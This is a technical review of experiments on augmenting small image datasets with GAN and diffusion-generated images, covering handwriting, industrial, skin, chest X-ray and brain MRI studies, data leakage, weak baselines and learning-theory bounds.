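Antoniou, Storkey and Edwards deliberately used external data in *Data Augmentation Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). Their DAGAN suits someone who has a few examples of each character in an unfamiliar alphabet and many examples from other alphabets. Its generator compresses a real image into a vector, combines the vector with random noise, and turns the result into a new image that should belong to the same class.

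The discriminator receives either a real pair, which is x and another real image of the same class, or a fake pair, which is x and the generator's version of it. Two people's drawings of a character are never identical, so the discriminator can reject mere copies of x. Neither network receives class labels, so the generator has to learn changes that preserve an image's class whatever that class is, such as the ways handwriting varies. It can then apply these changes to characters it has never seen.

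Antoniou and colleagues trained a DAGAN on 1,200 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and tested it on other Omniglot characters. They used the same generator for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. They also trained a second DAGAN on photographs of faces and tested it on people who were not in the training photographs.

| Dataset | Real images per class | Ordinary augmentation | Ordinary augmentation + DAGAN |
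|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 5 | 69.0% | 82.1% |
| Omniglot | 10 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Omniglot | 15 | 82.0% | 87.4% |
| EMNIST | 15 | 73.9% | 76.1% |
| EMNIST | 25 | 78.4% | 80.3% |
| EMNIST | 50 | 81.5% | 82.8% |
| EMNIST | 100 | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Faces | 5 | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Faces | 15 | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| Faces | 25 | 58.0% | 58.5% |

These results are better evidence than most because they are averages over five runs and improve on a baseline that already used ordinary augmentation. As with DADA, the gain shrank as the number of real examples grew. However, the choice of transformations weakened the baseline. They were noise, small shifts and random quarter-turns, and a quarter-turn can change one letter into another, such as N into Z. Better transformations might have left DAGAN less room to improve. Antoniou and colleagues also gave the classifier information about which images were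 real and which were generated, and found this crucial to getting the full benefit.

Another experiment in the paper partly separates the GAN's contribution from the benefit of having 1,200 other characters. It uses a matching network, which learns from the other characters how to compare two images, then classifies a new image by comparing it with one example of each of 20 new characters. This network can use the outside data without any generator. Adding DAGAN images raised its accuracy from 96.9% to 97.4% on Omniglot and from 59.5% to 61.3% on EMNIST, but made no difference on faces. Comparing raw pixels, which involves no learning from the other characters, gave 26.7% on Omniglot without DAGAN and 60.5% with it. So DAGAN helped far more when the classifier had no other access to the outside characters.

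### Devanagari digits

A more recent success looks closer to the plant pathologist's situation. *NepScript Genesis* (Gurung, Neupane and Acharya, 2026) used an automatic search to design a GAN for handwritten digits in Devanagari, the script of Nepali and Hindi. A classifier trained on 250 real images per class scored 91.0% on 3,000 test images. It scored 96.5% when the training data also included about 1,000 generated images per class.

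Both classifiers also had light ordinary augmentation, in the form of small rotations and shifts. But the result comes from a single random seed, and three features of the experiment probably favour the GAN:

- Each classifier trained for 30 passes through its data, so the one with generated images received about five times as many parameter updates.
- The classifier was tiny, with one convolutional layer of eight filters. Gurung and colleagues chose it to leave room for improvement and expect a smaller gain with a larger network.
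- The GAN seems to have trained on the whole collection of 20,000 digits, eight times as many as the classifier had. The paper describes no smaller training set for it and doesn't mention excluding the test digits.

If the GAN trained on the whole collection, this experiment resembles the one in which SNGAN had seen all of CIFAR-10. Retraining the GAN on only the 2,500 digits and giving the baseline classifier five times as many passes would show how much of the 5.5 points remains.

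### Later GANs against ordinary augmentation

Ribas, Casaca and Fares (2025), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks and Deep Learning Data Augmentation*, compared StyleGAN3 with five kinds of ordinary augmentation on three small datasets. They trained every model from scratch and enlarged each training set to between two and six times its original size. At each size, every method supplied the same number of extra images, which is a fair way to match training effort.

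Random Erasing, which blanks out a random rectangle in each image, came closest to matching StyleGAN3. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier, DenseNet121. "Best" is the highest of each method's five results, and "mean" is their average. Ribas and colleagues use the best results to report the gains.

| Dataset (training images) | No augmentation | StyleGAN3, best | StyleGAN3, mean | Random Erasing, best | Random Erasing, mean |
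|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf textures (800) | 76.9% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| Tissue samples (4,480) | 90.5% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 91.9% |
| Satellite images of coffee (2,584) | 92.1% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 92.9% |

On leaf textures, StyleGAN3 raised accuracy by 17 points, and blanking out rectangles in the images raised it by 16. The two methods' best results differ by four test images on the leaves, one on the tissue and two on the coffee. Picking the best of five test results inflates the reported accuracy of both methods. On the coffee images, StyleGAN3's mean accuracy is slightly below the accuracy without augmentation, and its individual results range from 89.5% to 95.2%.

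Even this comparison may favor the GAN, because Ribas and colleagues made a fixed set of transformed copies. Most people apply a new random transformation each time they feed the classifier an image, which gives more variety with no extra effort. Ribas and colleagues also tested two older GANs, DCGAN and SAGAN, whose best results on the tissue samples were 89.7% (below the baseline) and 92.0%.

FastGAN did much better against ordinary augmentation in an industrial task. In *Impact of Using GAN Generated Synthetic Data*, Stuyck and Demeester (2024) had 498 training photographs of a tank in a chemical plant, labelled only as showing foam or not. They retrained FastGAN on random subsets and doubled the size of each subset with either generated images or ordinary transformations. For classifiers trained with GAN images, the last column gives the share of the pixels behind their decisions that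 lay where a human expert would look.

| Real images | Real only | + ordinary augmentation | + FastGAN | Relevant pixels, with FastGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 43% | 45% | 73% | 40% |
| About 125 | 52% | 57% | 77% | 53% |
| About 250 | 57% | 60% | 91% | 78% |
| About 375 | 80% | 79% | 90% | 79% |
| 498 | 87% | 87% | 94% | 86% |

This is the best result here for a GAN trained only on scarce data. Both methods added the same number of images, so extra training can't easily explain the difference between them. But half of the test photographs show foam, so guessing would score 50%, and the classifiers trained on 250 or fewer real images had barely learned anything. Some of the gain comes from improving a classifier that had failed to train.

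The fixed camera probably matters too. FastGAN only has to learn how foam, weather and daylight change one scene, which is far easier than learning a varied collection. The fixed camera also makes ordinary augmentation less useful, because rotating or rescaling the photographs produces views it will never record. Changes in brightness might have been a stronger baseline.

Accuracy alone can be misleading, as the last column shows. With 125 real images or fewer, classifiers trained with FastGAN's images were over 70% accurate, but about half or more of the pixels behind their decisions were outside the relevant part of the tank. Stuyck and Demeester conclude that these classifiers are unreliable. Such a classifier could fail when something irrelevant in the scene changes, like the leaf classifier that relied on cloudy skies.

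### Diffusion models trained on the same images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, retrained a diffusion model called EDM on subsets of CIFAR-10, much as Shmelkov and colleagues had retrained SNGAN. For comparison, they also used images from Stable Diffusion, a generator pre-trained on a huge collection of captioned web images. They trained all their classifiers in the table with random crops and flips, and each figure is an average of three runs.

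| Real images | Alone | + as many real | + as many from EDM | + as many from Stable Diffusion | + 5 times as many from EDM | + 5 times as many from Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33.2% | 40.8% | 37.2% | 40.5% | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| 5,000 | 74.2% | 83.6% | 81.5% | 79.0% | 86.2% | 82.6% |

EDM used no outside data, yet its images helped even when it trained on only 50 photographs per class. Some of its images of cats and dogs were almost unrecognisable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the assumptions built into the generator still give such images useful features, such as the outline of a horse or the texture of a frog's skin.

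With 5,000 real images, adding an equal number of generated ones lowered test accuracy by 3.0 points with SNGAN and raised it by 7.3 with EDM. The better generator may not explain the whole difference, because the baselines differ as well. The classifier in the SNGAN experiment scored 80.9% on real images alone, nearly as high as the 81.5% that Wang, Zhang and colleagues reached with EDM images added. They also fixed the number of passes through the data, so a larger training set meant more updates.

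Their experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, answer the second objection. They started with 26,000 real images and trained the generator, another diffusion model called DiT, from scratch. Every classifier received the same 120,000 updates. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 67.0% when they added 26,000 generated images, and to 70.1% when they added 130,000. So a generator trained without outside data can improve a classifier with the same number of updates, at least when there are 260 real images per class.

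The benefit depended on the classifier. Adding 6,500 generated images to 6,500 real ones raised a ResNet-50's test accuracy from 26.1% to 34.4%, but a vision transformer's only from 15.6% to 15.8%.

Diffusion samples also worked best alongside ordinary augmentation. On the full CIFAR-10, a classifier scored 85.0% with no augmentation, 89.0% with flips, 89.9% with crops and 90.5% with EDM's images alone. Flips and crops together gave 93.4%, and adding EDM's images to both gave 95.4%.

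### How many generated images equal one real image?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula to their CIFAR-10 results for EDM:

$$\frac{n_{\text{syn}}}{n_{\text{base}}} \approx 0.88^{\,n_{\text{base}}/5000}\left(2.53^{\,n_{\text{real}}/n_{\text{base}}}-1\right)$$

Here n_base is the number of real images at the start, n_real is the number of real images added, and n_syn is the number of generated images that would raise accuracy by the same amount. Starting from 5,000 real images, the formula equates 5,000 more real images with about 6,700 generated ones, and 10,000 more real images with about 23,800 generated ones. The average number of generated images needed to match each added real image rises from 1.3 to 2.4, because later samples increasingly repeat what earlier ones contain.

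The measured accuracies suggest that replacing each real image takes even more generated images than these estimates imply. It took about 10,000 generated images to match the accuracy from 5,000 real ones. Training on 25,000 generated images gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for 10,000 real ones.

Real images had a much larger advantage over generated ones on ImageNet-100, whose photographs are more varied. Starting from 26,000 images, adding 13,000 real ones gave 70.7% test accuracy, slightly more than adding 130,000 generated ones, so one real image was worth more than ten generated ones. Neither dataset's figure may hold for a new dataset or for a GAN, but the results clearly favor real images. If the pathologist can photograph more leaves cheaply, she should do that first.

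### What outside data adds

External data helped most where real images were scarcest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 6,500 real ImageNet-100 images and got 26.1% accuracy. Adding 65,000 images from a generator trained on the same 6,500 images raised accuracy to 36.6%. Adding 65,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3 instead raised it to 64.8%, and adding 65,000 real photographs raised it to 79.9%.

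Outside data is less useful when it doesn't fit the task. On CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion's images were more useful for training than EDM's with 500 real photographs, but less useful with 5,000. The larger set gave EDM enough data to learn what CIFAR-10's pictures look like, while Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images unlike them, such as the inside of a ship.

Differences in pre-training data also complicate comparisons between GANs and diffusion models. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023) added generated images to the full ImageNet training set. Adding a few BigGAN-deep images raised accuracy slightly, but as their number approached the number of real images, accuracy fell below the level reached with real images alone. Images from a fine-tuned diffusion model raised accuracy substantially for many classifiers.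 But that model had been pre-trained on other images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage came from being a diffusion model.

### Specialised images

Outside data may help less when it contains nothing similar to the task. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with seven generation methods and 362 photographs of simulated injuries. They trained StyleGAN2 directly on the photographs. Three methods generated new images from large pre-trained models: a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, DreamBooth (which teaches a diffusion model a new concept from a few examples) and OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, which the researchers could not fine-tune. The other three altered a real photograph: Img2Img, which adds noise to the photograph and then removes it, Img2Img combined with DreamBooth, and IP-Adapter, which uses the photograph as a visual prompt.

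The baseline was AugMix, which applies several random chains of transformations to an image and blends the results with the original. Every method enlarged each class to 2,000 images. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained end to end on each of five injury tasks. The table gives the change in macro-recall (the average of the recalls for each class) relative to AugMix.

| Method | Mean change (points) | Worst task | Best task | Tasks improved |
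|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | −2.2 | −20.5 | +8.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.7 | −9.5 | +0.1 | 1 of 5 |
| DreamBooth | −2.2 | −8.2 | +2.3 | 2 of 5 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | −13.7 | −26.9 | +4.7 | 1 of 5 |
| Img2Img | +3.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 | 3 of 5 |
| Img2Img + DreamBooth | +4.2 | −0.9 | +9.3 | 4 of 5 |
| IP-Adapter | +6.7 | −4.2 | +32.6 | 3 of 5 |

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues correctly conclude that no method consistently beat AugMix, but consistency is a demanding standard, and all three methods that altered real photographs beat AugMix on average. The results are also uncertain. Each task had one fixed validation set, containing 30% of a small and unbalanced collection, so a few photographs of a rare injury could change the result by many points.

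They then repeated the comparison, without StyleGAN2 or gpt-image-1.5, on a larger dataset of robot weld photographs. Starting with 500 real images per class, AugMix reached a macro-recall of 80.5%, and the diffusion methods between 75.4% and 77.8%. They count this as another failure for generated images. But their "real data only" figure of 77.5% seems to come from 2,000 real images per class. The diffusion methods came close to that with a quarter as many real photographs, so without a result for 500 real images per class alone, it's hard to tell whether the generated images helped.

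### Pre-trained classifiers and retrieved images

A classifier can also learn from outside data without a generator. The pathologist could start with a network pre-trained on millions of photographs and train only its last layers on her leaf images. Ribas and colleagues trained their classifiers from scratch, so their results don't show what StyleGAN3 would add to a pre-trained one. DAGAN's small gain over a matching network suggests StyleGAN3 might not add much.

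In their main experiment, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues gave every classifier features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained network. Without augmentation, the classifiers still collapsed to predicting the most common class, which gives a macro-recall of 50% on two-class tasks. Repeating the real photographs until each class had 2,000 raised macro-recall to 63.1% for severe bleeding and 67.7% for torso injuries, but lowered it to 44.2% for head injuries.

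Repeating real images adds no new ones, but it balances the classes and gives the classifier more updates. Using a generator to fill each class up to 2,000 images does both too. An experimenter who compares generated images only with the original unbalanced set would credit the generator with any improvement that comes from balancing and extra updates.

Tests of a generator pre-trained on outside data should also compare its images with an equal number of matching real photographs retrieved from that data. A 2024 study by Geng and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Hussing and colleagues, found that retrieved real images can train a classifier better than synthetic ones. Stable Diffusion 3's large gain on ImageNet-100 needs this control, because 65,000 matching photographs from its pre-training data might have produced a larger gain.

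Retrieval isn't always possible, because the company behind a commercial generator may not release its training images, and a web collection may contain no labelled photographs of the leaf disease the pathologist is studying. She can still compare the generator with a pre-trained classifier.

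## Do GAN samples help on small medical datasets?

GAN samples have raised accuracy on several small medical datasets, but the gains tend to be smaller in experiments with strong baselines and repeated runs. In the more careful classification studies, the gain was about one percentage point or too small to distinguish from chance.

Medicine became the main use of GAN augmentation because medical data are hard to collect. Rare diseases have few patients, privacy rules limit the sharing of scans, and labeling usually requires a specialist. Ordinary augmentation is also less useful in medicine. Stretching a microscope image of cells gives plausible cells, but Bowles, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *GAN Augmentation* that stretching a brain scan can produce impossible anatomy. They hoped a GAN could instead learn realistic variation, such as differences in the size of the brain's fluid-filled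 ventricles.

### Liver lesions

The result that made the practice popular came from Frid-Adar, Diamant and colleagues (2018). In *GAN-based Synthetic Medical Image Augmentation for increased CNN Performance*, they used 182 CT images of liver lesions: 53 cysts, 64 metastases (cancer that has spread from another organ) and 65 hemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels). They divided the patients into three groups, trained a small network on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this until every lesion had been tested.

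With the real images alone, the network was 57% accurate. Adding rotated, flipped, shifted and rescaled copies raised accuracy to 78.6%, where it levelled off at about 5,000 copies per group. The researchers then trained a separate DCGAN for each type of lesion, using the transformed copies because there were too few originals. They added between 300 and 12,000 generated lesions per group, and accuracy peaked at 85.7% with 3,000.

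Longer training probably doesn't explain this gain. Frid-Adar and colleagues also tried up to 15,000 ordinary copies per group, which gave the network more updates than the GAN images did but no more accuracy. The GANs also had no access to the test lesions. *Synthetic Data Augmentation using GAN for Improved Liver Lesion Classification* (2018), a shorter account of the experiment, states that the team kept training and test data completely separate at every step.

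The number of correctly classified lesions rose by 13, from 143 to 156 out of 182. Eight of the 13 were metastases, many of which the network had previously mistaken for harmless hemangiomas. But Frid-Adar and colleagues chose the number of generated images by comparing accuracy on the same 182 lesions, so the 85.7% accuracy is probably somewhat optimistic. A conditional GAN gave only 81.3%, still above the baseline. They don't report how much accuracy varies between repeated runs.

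Two radiologists also examined the 182 real lesions and 120 generated ones. They told real from generated correctly 62.5% and 58.6% of the time, and answering "real" every time would have scored 60.3%. Each radiologist identified the type of lesion about equally well in real and generated images, which suggests that most labels were plausible.

### Segmentation with fewer scans

Bowles and colleagues tested how the benefit of GAN samples depends on the amount of real data. Their task was segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel rather than to the whole image. Their GAN generated each image with its segmentation as an extra channel, so every sample came with pixel labels.

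They scored the results with the Dice coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here A is the set of pixels the network marks, and B is the set a human expert marks. The score is 100% if the two sets match exactly and 0% if they don't overlap.

Bowles and colleagues trained models to outline fluid around the brain in CT scans, using 500 training slices, and areas of damaged white matter in MR scans, using about 49 training scans. When they reduced the real data, they also retrained the GAN on the reduced set. The table gives average Dice scores with no generated data and with half as many generated patches as real ones. They repeated each CT experiment 8 times and each MR experiment 14 times.

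| Real data used | CT, real only | CT, real + GAN | MR, real only | MR, real + GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.9 | 89.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 86.0 | 87.3 | 61.4 | 63.7 |
| 10% | 76.9 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 57.2 |

GAN samples helped most when real data were scarce. With only about five MR scans, adding them raised the Dice score by 5 points, although scores without them varied a lot (standard deviation 6.65 points). With all the MR scans, adding GAN samples lowered the score slightly, and doubling the number of samples lowered it further, to 64.8. More detailed tests on the CT scans suggested that the benefit also falls with the very smallest training sets, probably because the GAN has too little data to learn from.

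Rotation alone did slightly better than the GAN alone at every dataset size. With 10% of the CT data, the Dice score was 75.1 with neither, 76.3 with the GAN, 76.9 with rotation and 78.4 with both. Bowles and colleagues think a GAN fills gaps between training images, while ordinary augmentation can extend the data beyond its original range. Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

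These results may not carry over to classification. Five brain scans contain many thousands of labelled pixels, and Bowles and colleagues could cut 80,000 overlapping patches from them to train the GAN. A classifier that assigns one diagnosis to each scan would have only five labels to train on.

### A critical review of skin-lesion studies

Bissoto, Valle and Avila couldn't get reliable gains from GAN augmentation on skin lesions, so they looked at how other researchers had achieved theirs. For *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis*, they collected papers from a series of skin-imaging workshops and a Google Scholar search that returned 251 results. They excluded surveys, papers without experiments, and papers that didn't use GANs to augment medical data. To make the number manageable, they then kept only papers from leading conferences and their workshops,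 or from journals with an impact factor of at least 3.

This left 18 papers, ten on classification and eight on segmentation. Most reported gains of a few points. The largest single figure for classification accuracy was a gain of 7.1 points, reported by Frid-Adar and colleagues. Only one paper reported a range that included a loss.

Bissoto and colleagues found four recurring flaws, though not every paper had all of them:

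- Some gave the GAN-augmented classifier better access to data, especially by choosing its settings on the test set.
- Some tuned the augmented classifier more thoroughly than the baseline.
- Some used a baseline without good ordinary augmentation or other current training methods.
- Some ignored random variation, for example by training each classifier only once.

They designed their own experiments to avoid these flaws. They trained a classifier, pre-trained on ImageNet, to separate melanoma from benign lesions using 14,805 real images and strong ordinary augmentation. They tried four GANs, several mixing ratios up to 1, and four ways of choosing samples: at random, for variety, or by taking those that were easiest or hardest for another classifier. They ran each experiment ten times and measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random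 benign lesion.

The GANs gave no significant advantage on test images similar to the training data, and adding more generated images tended to make results worse. These test images were dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a magnifying device that reveals structures in the skin. A third dermoscopic test set, from a different source, also showed no improvement.

The results were better on derm7pt-clinic, one of two sets of photographs taken with ordinary cameras. Most of the augmented classifiers beat the baseline significantly there, and StyleGAN2 helped the most. On the other set, dermofit, the results mostly resembled those on dermoscopic images. So knowing that a test set differs from the training data isn't enough to predict that augmentation will help.

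GAN samples didn't consistently help even when real images were scarce. Bissoto and colleagues cut the classifier's real images to as few as about 925, but used a StyleGAN2 trained on all 14,805, so its samples could carry information from images withheld from the classifier. Even with this advantage, no mixture of real and generated images beat the real images alone on the dermoscopic test sets, though several did on the two sets of ordinary photographs.

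### Chest X-rays

In *Additional Look into GAN-based Augmentation for Deep Learning COVID-19 Image Classification*, Fedoruk, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a GAN becomes more useful than ordinary augmentation as data become scarcer. They used four classes of chest X-ray: COVID-19, viral pneumonia, other lung opacity and healthy. For each reduced training set, they retrained StyleGAN2-ADA, which adjusts its augmentation to limit discriminator overfitting. They then added 1,000 images per class, either generated by the GAN or produced by ordinary augmentation. The table gives accuracy on 5,446 test images, and its last row comes from their earlier study.

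| Real images per class | No augmentation | Ordinary augmentation | GAN augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.3% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.0% | 87.0% | 86.2% |
| 2,000 | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |

Fedoruk and colleagues found that GAN augmentation beat no augmentation at every dataset size but never beat ordinary augmentation. It trailed ordinary augmentation most with 500 images per class. They trained each classifier five times but tested only the run with the best validation accuracy, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The GAN took about a week to train on one graphics card.

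Soad, Rafiuddin and colleagues reported a much better result with 679 chest X-rays in *Cross-Domain Adversarial Augmentation* (May 2026). AUROC was 0.86 with real images alone, 0.89 with ordinary augmentation and 0.93 with GAN samples, so the GAN's advantage over ordinary augmentation was 0.04.

Even that advantage is uncertain. Soad and colleagues do not report repeated runs, the size of their test set, or whether they kept patients separate between training and test sets. If they tested on a fifth of the collection, or about 136 images, split evenly between two classes, the standard error of each AUROC would be nearly 0.03.

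The quality scores that Soad and colleagues report are also hard to believe. Their FID of 0.12 for the X-rays is far below even the 2.1 that Shmelkov and colleagues measured between sets of real photographs. This is almost certainly not a standard FID, perhaps because Soad and colleagues used different features or rescaled them. They sensibly recommend giving more weight to the classifier's improvement than to these scores, but their classifier experiment needs more detail to support the claim.

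### Brain scans

Noriega Cedeño ran a more carefully controlled test on BRISC, the public collection of brain scans. He trained twelve StyleGAN2-ADA generators on 310 to 521 images each. He added one or two generated scans per real scan, with or without filtering, and trained each classifier ten times, each with a different random seed. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's initial parameters and the order of the images.

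The classifiers were a random forest (a collection of decision trees) using fixed Inception features, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and a MobileViTV2 network pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy on 1,000 real test scans.

| Classifier | Real only | 1 generated per real | 2 generated per real | 1 filtered per real | 2 filtered per real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
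| Random forest | 80.7% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 79.6% | 80.3% |
| Small network | 93.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| MobileViTV2 | 94.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.7% |

Noriega Cedeño compared many outcomes, which makes false positives likely. Twenty independent tests of a useless method at the usual 5% threshold will produce one significant result on average. He corrected for this with the Holm method, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure.

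None of the small network's accuracy gains were statistically significant, and their 95% confidence intervals included zero even before the correction. Three of MobileViTV2's four gains were significant after the correction. The largest was 1.02 points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.54), with one filtered GAN-generated scan per real scan.

The 1.02 figure comes from a paired comparison of predictions on individual test scans. Average accuracy over ten seeds rose by only 0.80 points, from 94.18% to 94.98%. By this measure, the small network's best gain was larger, at 1.07 points. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that MobileViTV2 benefited more than the small network.

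Lack of variety was a bigger limitation than lack of realism. Noriega Cedeño showed 2,016 scans, half of them generated, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and counted only the 899 for which it correctly identified both the diagnosis and the viewing plane. On those, it distinguished real from generated scans with 57.73% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But each generator covered less than 9% of its real images by the recall measure, so scans that were convincing individually could still add little variety.

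The 104 duplicate images that he removed could have distorted the results considerably. Of these, 97 showed meningiomas, the class on which all three classifiers did worst, and the test set had only 306 meningiomas. A classifier that memorised the duplicates would therefore have appeared much better at recognising meningiomas. He left in 356 possible near-duplicates that a looser check had flagged, and the collection has no patient identifiers to show whether different scans came from the same person.

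In September 2026, *Does DCGAN-Based Synthetic Augmentation Improve Brain Tumor MRI Classification?* reported no gain. Khan and bin Aslam added 500 DCGAN images to the 1,400 real training scans in each of four classes. Accuracy on 1,600 test scans was 96% with and without the DCGAN images.

Accuracy stayed the same, but the classifier made different errors. It mistook fewer gliomas for meningiomas (31 instead of 39) but called more gliomas healthy (28 instead of 18), which is a more serious mistake. Each condition was run with only one seed, so this change could be due to chance.

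The GAN had little opportunity to help in this experiment because the generated scans were poor, with FIDs between 209 and 314, and the classifier started from a network already trained to recognise brain tumours. The paper is also inconsistent about AUROC, which falls from 0.987 to 0.982 in the abstract and from 0.9954 to 0.9942 in the results.

Haider and Figini (2026), in *A Controlled Benchmark of Quantum-Latent GAN Augmentation for Brain MRI*, come closer to testing the effect of scarcity. They retrained a GAN on between 5% and 100% of 9,650 training scans and added 300 generated scans per class. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy over eight classifier seeds. The last column gives the average structural similarity between pairs of generated scans, where 1 means identical.

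| Real training scans | Real only | Real + GAN | Similarity of generated scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 480 | 78.3% ± 2.5 | 79.8% ± 1.1 | 0.95 |
| About 970 | 83.7% ± 1.8 | 84.5% ± 1.4 | 0.89 |
| About 2,400 | 91.6% ± 0.4 | 90.4% ± 1.4 | 0.64 |
| 9,650 | 94.8% ± 1.3 | 95.4% ± 0.6 | 0.46 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A version whose generator used a simulated quantum circuit did no better. With about 480 real scans, the GAN had severe mode collapse and produced blurry, nearly identical images. Haider and Figini conclude that any small benefit with a dataset this size comes from regularisation, not new variety.

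### Patients on both sides of the split

A test set can contain patients from the training set even when no images are duplicated. An MR scan consists of many slices, so a random split of the slices usually puts some from each patient in both sets. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) explains that slices from the same patient can share anatomy, lesion shape and scanner characteristics. A classifier can then do well on the test set by recognising a patient's tumour instead of learning features of the diagnosis that apply to other patients.

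A random split makes this almost unavoidable. Suppose a patient has 13 slices and each has an 80% chance of going into the training set. For any one test slice, the probability that none of the other 12 is in the training set is

$$0.2^{12} \approx 4\times10^{-9}$$

or about four in a billion.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets of the public collection that Khan and bin Aslam used. It traced 201 of the 1,600 test images to an earlier release with patient identifiers. For 192 of those 201 (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient. The other test images have no known identifiers, so the share for the full test set is unknown.

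Leakage affects classifiers trained with and without GAN samples, but not necessarily equally. A GAN trained on some of a patient's slices can generate variations of that patient's tumour, which may help the classifier on the remaining slices but not on new patients. Leakage can also hide a real benefit by raising the baseline so high that little room is left to improve. Frid-Adar and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping all of a patient's lesions in the same group.

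Separating patients doesn't remove every shortcut. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) notes that public collections often combine several sources, and that almost all the "no tumour" images in the one it used came from a single source. A classifier can learn to recognise features produced by that source's scanner or image processing instead of the absence of a tumour. A GAN trained only on the "no tumour" class would probably reproduce those features and strengthen the shortcut. Testing on scans from another hospital would help expose the problem.

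### Weak baselines and extra training

A GAN can also look useful because it is compared with a poor method. In *Adversarial Augmentation for Enhancing Classification of Mammography Images*, Jendele, Skopek and colleagues (2019) used a GAN that turned healthy mammograms into cancerous-looking ones. Average AUROC over three runs was 0.820 with the GAN, 0.791 with ordinary augmentation and 0.835 with no augmentation. Ordinary augmentation lowered the AUROC, so beating it didn't show that the GAN helped. Jendele and colleagues describe the results in the abstract as promising compared with ordinary augmentation, but in the discussion they call them inconclusive.

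Noriega Cedeño, by contrast, compared GAN augmentation only with real images alone and not with ordinary augmentation, a limitation he states clearly. Flips or small changes in brightness might have given MobileViTV2 the same 1-point gain with far less computation than the twelve GANs, which took about 162 hours to train.

Haider and Figini trained every classifier for six passes through its data, so classifiers with more data also received more updates. Adding 1,200 generated scans to about 480 real ones made each pass three and a half times as long. The small gain at that size could therefore come partly from longer training.

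The same effect can make a GAN seem to speed up training. Noriega Cedeño's small network reached its best validation loss after an average of 177 passes with real scans alone and 99 passes with one generated scan per real scan. But each pass with generated scans was about twice as long, so the network had received slightly more updates than with real scans alone. He gave every MobileViTV2 condition the same maximum number of updates, which makes that model's gain more convincing.

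### Lucky runs and missing papers

Haider and Figini's results show how misleading a single run can be. With about 480 real scans, changing only the classifier's seed gave accuracies with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If two methods are equally good and both vary this much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2.5^2+2.5^2}\approx 3.5\text{ points}$$

Assuming a normal distribution, a GAN that had no effect on accuracy would appear to raise it by at least 3 points about one time in five. Retraining only the classifier may understate the uncertainty, because another GAN trained on the same scans could produce better or worse samples. Haider and Figini checked this at the two smallest dataset sizes by retraining the GAN with three seeds, and accuracy varied by up to 2.3 points.

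Publication bias makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 teams each try this useless GAN once, and only those that find a gain of at least 3 points publish. About four papers would appear, and all of them would report that the GAN helps, by an average of about 5 points.

The 18 papers that Bissoto and colleagues reviewed can't show how often this happens, because the review couldn't include unpublished failures. Limiting it to leading venues may also have favoured positive results. But almost every paper reports a gain, which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' own ten-run experiments, most of which found no gain.

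## What does learning theory say about when added samples help?

In learning theory, adding generated samples reduces the error that comes from having few examples but introduces error from the generator's mistakes. Theorems give upper bounds on both errors. For GANs, these bounds allow for a modest benefit when real images are scarce, but they are too loose to predict whether a particular GAN will help.

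### Two kinds of error

Suppose a classifier f misclassifies a share R_P(f) of real leaves and a share R_G(f) of generated ones. In a pool with mixing ratio α, its error rate differs from its error rate on real leaves by

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,\big(R_G(f)-R_P(f)\big)$$

The total variation distance limits this difference. It is

$$d_{TV}(P,G)=\max_A |P(A)-G(A)|$$

where A can be any set of labelled images, such as diseased leaves with faint spots. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same image. The labelled images that f misclassifies are one such set, so R_G(f) and R_P(f) can't differ by more than d_TV.

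On the pool, the best classifier for real leaves can therefore score up to α/(1+α) · d_TV worse than it deserves, and a rival can score better than it deserves by the same amount. Even with unlimited data, choosing the classifier that does best on the pool can cost up to

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{TV}(P,G)$$

in accuracy on real leaves.

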